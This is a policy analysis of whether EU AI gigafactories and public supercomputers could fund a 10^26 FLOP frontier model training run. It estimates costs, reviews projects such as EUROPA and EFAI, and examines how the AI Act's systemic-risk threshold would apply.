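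If the full amounts arrive, phase 2 will give public bodies another €1.6 billion to spend at each large site. A 10^26 run would use 11 percent of that at €2.50 an hour. The run could cost less, because 80 percent of the phase 2 price follows inflation and an index of rental prices for AI chips. If those rental prices halved and inflation were zero, the public price would fall by 40 percent and the run would cost about €105 million.

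### Is €2.50 a realistic price?

A rental price of €2.50 an hour is realistic for an H100. It equals about $2.88 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October completed rentals were priced at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53.

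Prices have fluctuated. Contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, then rose to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the price on the trading platform Ornn reached $3.28 in early September, up 22 percent in a month. The market may have turned since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. A public buyer who signs in 2027 will keep paying the price in the first contract until about 2033, whether market prices rise or fall.

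But the H100 is an old chip, and the gigafactories will buy new ones. EconoTimes put the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. If a B300 does the 16-bit work of 2.5 H100s, the equivalent of an hour of H100 training costs $4.34, or about €3.77. A 10^26 run would then cost €265 million, or two thirds of the public money at a large site in phase 1.

That figure is probably too high for a gigafactory. It is based on the current market price, when the newest chips are scarce, while the public bodies would be buying five years of computing in advance and expecting a discount. But they would also be buying software and support, which raises the price. A range of €175 million to €265 million seems fair for 16-bit training, with the lower end requiring a good deal on modern hardware.

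### One undivided block

Even if public bodies pay for 70 million chip-hours, a publicly backed training run can use them well only if it gets many chips at once. Chips training one model have to work on it together, and a model that takes 800 days to train will be outdated by the time it is finished. Using all 70 million hours would take 73 days on the 40,000 chips of a large phase 1 site, 146 days on half of them, and about ten months on 10,000.

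Section 3.e of the tender covers exceptionally heavy workloads, such as training large foundation models. The consortium must provide the computing power for these as a single, undivided allocation and give it priority, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". A contracting authority has to make the request, so a developer can't invoke the clause directly. The authority and the consortium then agree on the arrangements.

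Under a best-efforts duty, an operator that tries properly and fails has normally kept its side of the contract. The clause sets no minimum number of chips, no maximum waiting time and no required duration for the block, so an operator that offered 5,000 chips next spring could plausibly claim to have met this duty.

The operator's other customers are the main obstacle. SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories take chips on contracts of four or five years, often 50 or 100 megawatts at a time. Cloud companies like these deals because they can borrow against them. A consortium that has to raise billions will want them too, and once it has promised its chips to such a customer, it can't clear the site for 73 days. Finding spare chips elsewhere could also be difficult. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

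The timing of payment could also be a problem. Public bodies would pay a large site about €80 million a year, so a €175 million run would use more than two years of their computing in two and a half months. The operator would deliver most of that computing long before it was paid. It might accept this from a customer as reliable as the EU, perhaps with a revised payment schedule, but the undivided-allocation clause doesn't oblige it to.

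The best time for a very large run is probably when new machines have just arrived and the operator hasn't yet filled them, at the opening in late 2028 or early 2029 and again when phase 2 expands the site. A contracting authority that wanted such a run would do well to negotiate the block before the consortium signs its big commercial customers.

### 8-bit training, reinforcement learning and several sites

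Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the time and cost almost in half. Chips such as the H100 and GB300 do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and an 8-bit operation still counts as one operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely this way in 2024. The saving is less than half because some steps need greater precision, and the network and memory may not keep up with the faster arithmetic.

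This largely offsets the flaw in the index. With the full gain, the training run on a large phase 1 site built from GB300s would take 67 days instead of 133, slightly less than the original 73. The official H100-equivalents are therefore a fair guide for a team that can train well in 8 bits, but they overstate the computing power available to other teams. If developers learn to train large models reliably in 4 bits, the index will understate the machines' useful computing power.

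Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually has lower chip utilisation than the initial training on text, which it follows. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software strengthens whatever led to good grades. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. Utilisation is lower because the model writes its answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory.

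If 30 percent of the 10^26 operations go into reinforcement learning at 15 percent utilisation and the rest into ordinary training at 40 percent, the run needs 105 million H100-hours instead of 70 million, and costs €263 million at €2.50 an hour. These percentages are illustrative, and good engineering can raise utilisation. Reinforcement learning also has looser hardware requirements, because producing attempts suits low-precision arithmetic and separate groups of chips can do it without constant communication. A developer could do the ordinary training first, in one undivided block, and then much of the reinforcement learning on the ordinary public share.

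In either case, the project must also cover the cost of testing data and settings on smaller models first, and of any large runs that fail. If this work took as much computing as the final run, the cost of a €175 million project would double to €350 million, using nearly all the public money at a large site.

The last possibility is to train one model at several sites. Normally all the chips exchange their corrections to the model after every batch of text, often every few seconds, and long-distance links are too slow for that at full scale. Researchers have developed methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results less often. These methods greatly reduce traffic between sites, but they can make training somewhat less efficient, and a failure at one site can hold up the others.

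If such methods worked well at this scale, the undivided block would matter much less. At €2.50 an hour, the €2 billion of public money for phase 1 pays for a combined average of about 18,000 H100-equivalents across all seven gigafactories. Together they could finish a 10^26 run in 160 days without displacing any commercial customers. Using only Layer 2 time, the run would take about 290 days, and the EU and every host country would have to give it all of their Layer 2 time for that period. It would also have to run on machines that seven consortia had built with whatever chips they preferred.

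## Who could train a frontier model on public compute

No publicly funded European project has come close to a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The largest well-documented run, by Swiss researchers, was about a sixteenth of that size, and the EU's current flagship project has been promised roughly enough computing time for a run an eighth of that size. On 2 December 2026, seven governments launched a laboratory that might get enough computing time for a run of 10^26 FLOP, though they haven't said they want one.

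### Four kinds of developer

Four kinds of developer might use a public supercomputer or a gigafactory for a very large training run. Their models count as publicly trained only if public bodies paid for or allocated most of the computing.

| Developer | Who provides the computing | Publicly trained? |
|---|---|---|
| University consortium | Public bodies, through research allocations | Yes |
| Company that wins public computing time | Public bodies, plus whatever the company adds | Yes, if the award covers most of the training |
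| New European public laboratory | Governments, from their share of the machines | Yes, even if private money pays the staff |
| Commercial tenant of a gigafactory | The tenant, at market prices | No, unless a public grant pays most of the rent |

A company with a public award is a borderline case if it also has its own chips. Domyn, the Italian company that leads the EU's flagship project, is building a large supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Domyn (2026). If it did the initial training on public machines and then used twice as much compute for reinforcement learning at its own site, the finished model would fall outside the definition, even though the public had paid for the initial training. A public funder would benefit from deciding in advance which conditions still apply after that second stage.

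Commercial tenants are harder to classify. Public money helps build the site, but public bodies pay for their own hours and the tenant pays for the rest. Counting every tenant would include any American cloud company that leased space there. Open Future cites a Commission impact assessment which found that operators often lease new data centre space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner. A gigafactory could therefore host a 10^26 FLOP training run that had nothing to do with public research. Part-public ownership of the site, as in the Spanish bid, wouldn't make that run publicly funded, since the site's shareholders don't pay for a tenant's computing.

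### The record so far

The table lists some of the largest documented training runs by European projects on public machines, along with a recent small one. The totals are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token, except for TildeOpen's, which is an upper limit based on chip-hours.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
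| TildeOpen | Tilde, Latvia | 30 billion | – | below 2.8 × 10^24 |
| EuroLLM-22B | Consortium of universities and companies | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research group | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Domyn Edge | Domyn, Italy | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 |

Apertus took the most computing of these models, but it was trained in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much computing a training run took. BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, has two and a half times as many parameters as Apertus but took about a sixteenth of the computing, because its developers used much less text.

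Tilde won its computing time in the Large AI Grand Challenge, the Commission's first contest of this kind. The four winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours on the supercomputers LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* says they had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. Tilde used 2 million GPU hours, according to *Europe Expands Push for AI Sovereignty With Major Investments*. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, that would provide 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. LUMI's chips are older and slower, so the real total is probably well below that.

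The best-known university-led effort is OpenEuroLLM, in which universities, research centres and companies build open models for European languages. It has trained Prelude, a 9-billion-parameter model, and has since worked on one with 32 billion parameters. The larger model would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as Apertus used. The project's engineers work across several public supercomputers, including ones in Amsterdam, Kajaani, Barcelona, Bologna and Jülich. This gives them useful practice in moving between machines, but it falls far short of having tens of thousands of chips in one place for two months.

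### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission launched a more ambitious contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, on 13 February 2026. It wanted one project to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The winner would receive up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's overall computing capacity for one year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

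Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists the conditions for entry. A private company had to lead, so a university consortium couldn't have won on its own. The participating companies had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Applicants also needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, which very few European organisations have. The winner must publish the model's weights (its parameters) and comply with the AI Act.

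On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, 2026). Domyn is a Milan company formerly called iGenius, according to Trabucchi. The consortium includes two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, and plans to release a model of about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to 葉 (2026) in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*.

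The amount of computing in a 2.5 percent award depends on what counts as EuroHPC's capacity. JUPITER is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the older and smaller machines might bring the total to 40,000. The award would then provide 1,000 H100s for a year, or 8.8 million H100-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation. If the percentage applies only to EuroHPC JU's own share of the machines, the award is nearer 6 × 10^24 operations. New machines could raise either figure, and training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double it.

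EUROPA's training compute might fall above or below the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. A 10^26 FLOP training run would take about eight years of such compute awards.

The award is still large enough to meet the contest's size requirement if the consortium chooses a suitable design. DeepSeek's V3, a "mixture of experts" model of the kind the Commission encourages, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. EUROPA could train a similar model with plenty of compute left over. If all 500 billion parameters were used for every token, even the larger estimate of the award would be enough for only about 4 trillion tokens, less than a third of what Domyn used to train its much smaller Edge model.

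EUROPA may not outperform the best systems. It will appear more than two years after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Better methods and more computing could make it considerably stronger than V3, but the leading companies will also have had that time to improve their models. "Frontier" here describes EUROPA's parameter count more than its performance relative to competitors.

### A laboratory with half a JUPITER

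The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing so far to a plan for a public frontier laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission, as the French presidency announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They intend to combine public computing capacity with private investment. The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

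The most important number is the computing time, which Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche ouverte* (2026) puts at 100 million GPU hours a year. This is weak evidence, because Le Fil IA publishes AI-written summaries of other outlets' articles without a human reading them first. If the figure is right, EFAI would get more than ten times as much computing time as EUROPA. That would keep 11,400 chips busy all year, or a little under half of JUPITER.

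A year's allocation of 100 million hours on H100s would allow about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A single 10^26 FLOP run would use 70 percent of that allocation and take eight and a half months. On older chips with a third of the speed, the year's allocation would produce less than half of such a run. The states would also have to provide the hours on one machine, or on a few that could work together. On JUPITER, this would noticeably reduce the capacity available to other users.

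The governments have not yet made firm commitments. Paperjam's *IA: le Luxembourg au cœur d'un pari européen à 1 milliard* reports that each state's exact contribution is not yet fixed. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the laboratory's expected start. That is at least a year and a half before the first gigafactory is likely to open, so the laboratory's early work will have to run on existing machines.

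It also isn't clear that EFAI wants to train one enormous language model. Telecompaper describes EFAI's subject as frontier AI models, whereas Le Fil IA says it will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world. Research on new architectures uses a lot of computing for many small and medium experiments. A laboratory might scale up the best architecture at the end, but it might also find that its best idea needs less computing.

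Germany is making a similar bet through SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which is spending €125 million on a contest to create three European frontier laboratories. The contest starts with ten teams in July 2026 and supports them for 24 months. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI labs* reports that SPRIND told applicants to skip ahead to the next kind of architecture rather than try to catch up with OpenAI. The whole €125 million is less than the estimated cost of a 10^26 run, so the winners could afford one only with the follow-on funding, which might reach €1 billion.

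### The case for a public frontier model

Supporters of a public effort first argue that it would make Europe more independent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said when announcing EUROPA that Europe could lead in advanced AI "on its own terms". If European hospitals, ministries and factories come to depend on AI, a foreign company or government could raise the price, change the model or cut off access. An open European model would give these institutions a fallback, even if it were somewhat worse than the best models.

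They also value the experience of training a model. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, considers the expertise and infrastructure more important than the model itself. People learn much of the skill needed for a large training run by doing one, because failures that are rare on a thousand chips happen constantly on fifty thousand. On this view, a public project that produces a second-rate model can still be worth the money if the people who worked on it can then build the next one.

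Some advocates also argue that time is short. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that estimate from an EU envoy on 30 November. Taken literally, it gives Europe until mid-2028 at the latest, before the first gigafactories are likely to open. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), an independent expert plan, sets a target of 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. The plan's contributors include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, though not all contributors endorse every part of it.

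The most ambitious version is a "CERN for AI". The Commission has used that name for the gigafactories, which it promised would let all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models, according to Datacenter Forum's *EU launches InvestAI to mobilise 200 billion investment in AI*. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, uses it for an institution with its own mission and core funding, which is closer to the original CERN. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years and proposes a joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC JU. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of the money, and the institution could earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity.

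That is about thirty times EFAI's reported initial funding and more than three times the public money the EU hopes to spend on all seven gigafactories over both phases.

The safety argument for a CERN for AI begins with the race to release products, which gives companies reason to neglect safety research that delays a release or helps a rival. A public laboratory with nothing to sell could do that research and publish it. Its scientists could study a powerful model throughout training, with full access to the weights and data, whereas outside researchers usually get a finished product on the developer's terms. Governments would also have access to people who had built such a model and could judge what companies told them about their own models.

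The point about expertise is the most convincing, because it holds even if the public model trails the private ones. Access is also an advantage. OpenEuroLLM aims to release its data, training code and evaluation methods along with its models, which few commercial developers do. The claim about competition is weaker, because one more frontier developer could speed up the race, particularly if its founders justify it to taxpayers as a way to catch up.

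Openness also conflicts with caution. The Grand Challenge requires open weights, which nobody can recall after publication, and users can train away many of an open model's safeguards fairly cheaply. That risk may be acceptable for a model somewhat behind the leaders, since equally capable open models will already be available. Releasing a frontier model would be a much more serious decision, and a laboratory founded for safety might have to keep its best work private. Anyone proposing a public 10^26 run should specify whether the model is meant to be at the frontier or somewhat behind it.

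### The case against

The simplest objection is that few European customers need such a run. Most companies want to use an existing model, perhaps after fine-tuning it (a short extra round of training on their own data). This takes a small fraction of the computing. The Commission itself promotes using less computing. In *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*, it praises Dragon, a design whose first model has 3.6 billion parameters, for matching leading models with a third of the computing power and removing the need for large clusters. Such comparisons usually involve models of similar size, so Dragon doesn't prove that a small model can replace a frontier one. It does suggest that a typical manufacturer or bank would rather spend its money on a smaller, more efficient model.

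The Commission's president has moved in the same direction. In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen called a European AI essential for the continent's independence. A year later she said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, call this a major shift. Yet the Commission helped to launch EFAI less than three months after that statement. The launch is consistent with her later position if EFAI is a research laboratory looking for new ideas, but much less consistent if it is meant to compete with OpenAI.

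Skilled researchers are scarce too. Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the two Fraunhofer institutes in EUROPA, is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM. This helps knowledge pass between the projects, but it also suggests that few European teams can do this work. EFAI and SPRIND's ten teams will now recruit from the same pool and compete with private laboratories that can pay far more. EFAI's €160 million a year of private money could pay for several hundred very good researchers if governments supplied the computing for free. It is unclear whether they would come, but the chance to use 11,000 chips on open research might persuade some of them.

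Training text is also a constraint. Domyn used 13 trillion tokens for Edge. With the same amount of text, a 10^26 FLOP run would need a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, which would be an inefficient use of the compute. A more balanced run might use 280 billion parameters and 60 trillion tokens. Much of the extra text would have to be repeated or synthetic, especially in the smaller European languages. OpenEuroLLM has already turned to synthetic text through the MultiSynt project. Reinforcement learning eases the problem because the model produces its own attempts, but people still have to build the tasks and graders.

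A capable team that wanted to train a frontier model would still have to assemble computing time from the EU and the states, which each control their own part of the public share. In guidance written before the tender, EuroHPC JU said that states that commit money but do not become hosts could still buy time at the selected sites. That would bring in more money, but also more governments with their own users to satisfy.

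Those users are already seeking access. The European AI Forum wants priority for European start-ups, small firms and research institutions. RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, has been promised €600 million of gigafactory access (Gülen, 2025, *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*). If that comes out of the €1 billion the EU has for phase 1, scientists will get more than half of the EU's share. RAISE could in principle spend it all on one very large scientific model, but because it serves many disciplines, it will find it easier to approve hundreds of smaller projects. EuroHPC JU already warns applicants to *its call for AI and science projects* that high demand may limit access to parts of the existing supercomputers.

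Governments can also spend their AI money on things other than frontier models. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI technologies. A finance minister can defend spending on factory robots more easily than spending on a language model that might be obsolete by the time it is released.

Obsolescence is probably the hardest objection to answer. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model it released in 2024. A European project that completed a 10^26 FLOP run at a gigafactory in 2029 would have used less than three times as much compute, five years later. To stay near the frontier, it would soon need further, larger runs, but the public contract fixes its budget for five years. A single run would give the project experience and a useful open model, but not a lasting place at the frontier.

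This is a strong argument against a single prestige project but a weaker one against a laboratory like EFAI. If new architectures make current methods obsolete, a late starter has less to catch up on. But nobody knows whether they will, and private laboratories are looking for them too.

A publicly trained European model of around 10^25 FLOP is likely within two years, because EUROPA has the award and a release date. One of 10^26 FLOP before 2030 is possible but less likely than not.

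### Evidence that would change the odds

EFAI's founding agreements should be the first real test. If the states pool their hours on recent chips and let one job use most of them, the laboratory's director can decide whether to do a 10^26 run. If each state keeps control of its own machines and approves projects separately, the 100 million hours will matter much less than they seem to.

EUROPA will provide evidence about competence. The consortium could publish how many operations the training took, what utilisation it reached and how often the run failed. Good figures on a thousand chips wouldn't guarantee success on forty thousand, but poor ones would be a bad sign. Who uses the model will matter too. Sharka names two main obstacles, investment and persuading European companies to adopt home-grown systems. If those companies ignore a free model in their own languages, it will be harder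 to justify spending ten times as much on the next one.

The gigafactory bids contain evidence about demand. Open Future notes that bidders must show customer interest, for example through letters of intent and contracts signed in advance. A reservation of 20,000 chips for several months by one European developer would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Many letters from firms that want to run chatbots and analyse documents would support the sceptics' view, as would a contract giving most of the site to an American cloud company.

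None of this would settle whether a public frontier run is wise. Advocates could support the safety case by listing experiments that need a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and can't be done on a smaller open model or through an agreement with a private developer. They could make this list now, including the compute each experiment would need, with very little effort.

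## When a publicly trained model counts as a systemic-risk model

A general-purpose model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use ten times the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, so its provider would initially have all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. The model might not keep that status, because the Act defines the category by comparison with the most advanced models, and a European model finished in 2028 or later may be well behind them. The Commission can also change the threshold before then.

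### The route into the upper tier

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

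The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these rules. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Only a general-purpose model can count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission's rough test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model with one narrow skill falls outside the rules however large it is, and the Commission's examples include models of the weather and of physical systems. If the science institute RAISE used 10^26 FLOP to train a climate model, the presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply. It probably wouldn't apply to a model of DNA or protein sequences either, although such a model could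 be more hazardous than many chatbots.

A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run begins. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a developer whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model. If EUROPA, the consortium behind the EU's flagship project, released a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and added 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 would put the model above the threshold.

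The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. That margin could matter for EUROPA, whose computing award could put it above or below the threshold. A run of 10^26 floating-point operations would be well above the threshold even with a 30 percent error.

### What goes into the count

As a general rule, developers must count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides.

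| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and every later round that updates the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of any existing weights that the developer builds on | Training a separate "parent" model that the new model learns from |
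| | Experiments that only teach the developers something |

A team can't get below the systemic-risk compute threshold by using a lower-precision number format, but a project that uses half its computing time for experiments may have to report only the other half.

The Commission relies heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter, civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they call for the EU to be able to check claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Publicly trained models should be the easiest to check, because somebody has to award the chip-hours. EuroHPC JU, in which the Commission represents the EU, would know about a 70-million-hour allocation before the developer had used any of it.

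### Arguing a way out

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It bears the burden of proving that the model doesn't or won't match the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores. It can't rely on safeguards, because the European Commission regards a model with dangerous abilities as a systemic-risk model even if its safeguards are strong. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and end only if the Commission agrees.

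This procedure could matter a great deal to a European model that arrives late. The Commission says that "most advanced" doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability, so the standard rises as the best models improve. But it will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 would be at ten times the threshold but might still be far behind the leading models, and the guidelines don't specify which should count for more.

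The Commission has no settled way to measure the gap. One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining scores from several benchmarks into one measure and comparing it with a reference model chosen by the supervising authority. The suggested tests include HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Leading models already score close to the maximum on both, so a score based on them would hardly separate the best model from one two years behind. The method could work with harder tests, but somebody would have to keep replacing them.

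A provider that successfully contests its model's systemic-risk classification must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk.

### Designation under Annex XIII

The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the compute and the kinds of input and output, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. In a separate Q&A, the European Commission adds capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

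A model that trails the frontier could still count as a systemic-risk model because of its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and a free model in all 24 official languages might reach that number. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach and connects it with risks such as bias, which do more damage when more people use the model. But the number of users is hard to establish for open-weight models, because people who download the weights usually don't register as anyone's users.

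Designation is a limited safeguard because officials must decide to designate a model, and they need some evidence about it first. A provider that disagrees can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend giving the most expensive safety tests only to models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. They also call for robust, standardised safety benchmarks, which accurate classification would need.

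### Will the line stay at 10^25?

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself but the Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art.

Pressure to raise the threshold dates back to at least July 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. In February 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) relayed press reports that the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act for that year, but that work on qualitative criteria for designation would probably wait. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by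 April the Commission still hadn't committed itself, and that tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months.

The July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the 10^25 threshold, which still appears in the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, which concern high-risk systems, banned practices, the use of personal data to detect bias and the AI Office's enforcement role.

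If the threshold for systemic risk stays unchanged, it will cover more developers than the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice expected. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the chapter, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

A higher threshold could make the third premise false. If it were 10^26, a run of exactly that size would not trigger the presumption, which applies only above the threshold, and a developer could easily plan for slightly less. If it were 10^27, even a run that used a large gigafactory's entire phase 2 public budget, at €2.50 per H100-hour, would stay below it. France and Germany are also founders of EFAI, the planned public laboratory, and could be sponsoring a very large model while they ask for lighter rules.

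### A model that never leaves the laboratory

If EFAI trained a model using 10^26 FLOP and used it only for its own research, the systemic-risk duties wouldn't apply. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The Act also excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A body becomes a provider only when it places a model on the EU market.

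The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, including uploading a model to a public repository or offering it through a web service. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. A ministry that ran its own unreleased model to assess benefit claims would therefore be covered. The legal definition requires commercial activity, so a non-profit laboratory could still argue that it published its weights outside any such activity. The Commission makes no exception for non-profits in its examples, but it promises to assess each case individually.

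The research exclusion leaves a gap in the Act, because some dangers don't depend on release. Thieves can steal weights from a research institute, and a model with access to the institute's computers could cause harm there. If a developer intends to sell or publish a model, the risk duties apply from the start of the main training run. A laboratory with no such plan can train the same model without those duties, then decide to sell or publish it and notify the Commission afterwards. A public funder could close this gap by making notification a condition of the computing award.

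EUROPA can't use the exclusion, because it has to publish its weights.

### Open weights

The Act exempts providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold from most of their documentation duties. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a "research use only" licence doesn't qualify.

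Open-source models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold lose this relief. Their providers have to notify the Commission and make the models safe and secure, like other providers of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For EUROPA, training a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 9 × 10^24 could therefore mean much more work, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

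### Building on someone else's model

A developer that starts from another company's model becomes the provider of the resulting model only if its changes are significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

| Original model | Extra training | Total | Is the second developer a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
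| 3.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes, and the systemic-risk presumption applies |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No, although the total is over the line |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | No |

The first original model is the size of DeepSeek's V3. A European team that took V3's open weights and trained them much further would have to add DeepSeek's training compute to its own, and the total would exceed the compute threshold for systemic-risk models.

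The last row is the most troubling, because a publicly funded team could use 10^26 FLOP to improve a very large open model and, by the rough criterion, have no provider duties. The Commission could still apply the underlying test of whether the changes significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Changes from that much extra training almost certainly would.

The one-third rule also looks dated. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a much better reasoner, using about 5 percent of the chip-hours that V3 had taken. If another company had done this, the rule would not have made it a provider. When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to reach one third and said its approach might change. The European Commission (2025) has since published a study on identifying new models by changes in their behaviour, an approach that would fit a case like R1 better.

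### One model, two consortia

The compute threshold applies to the model, wherever the chips are. If two consortia train one model together at two gigafactories, or train two models separately and merge the weights, they add up their compute. The provider would usually be the coordinator, but could be the joint project itself, depending on the facts. A government that commissioned the model and published it under its own name would be the provider, since the legal definition includes public authorities.

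A handover between consortia is a harder case. In the table's second row, the first consortium could train a model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publish it, and another could add 2 × 10^24. The first consortium's model is under the threshold, and the second consortium hasn't done enough training to become a provider. As a result, nobody has systemic-risk duties for the final model, even though its total training compute is over the threshold.

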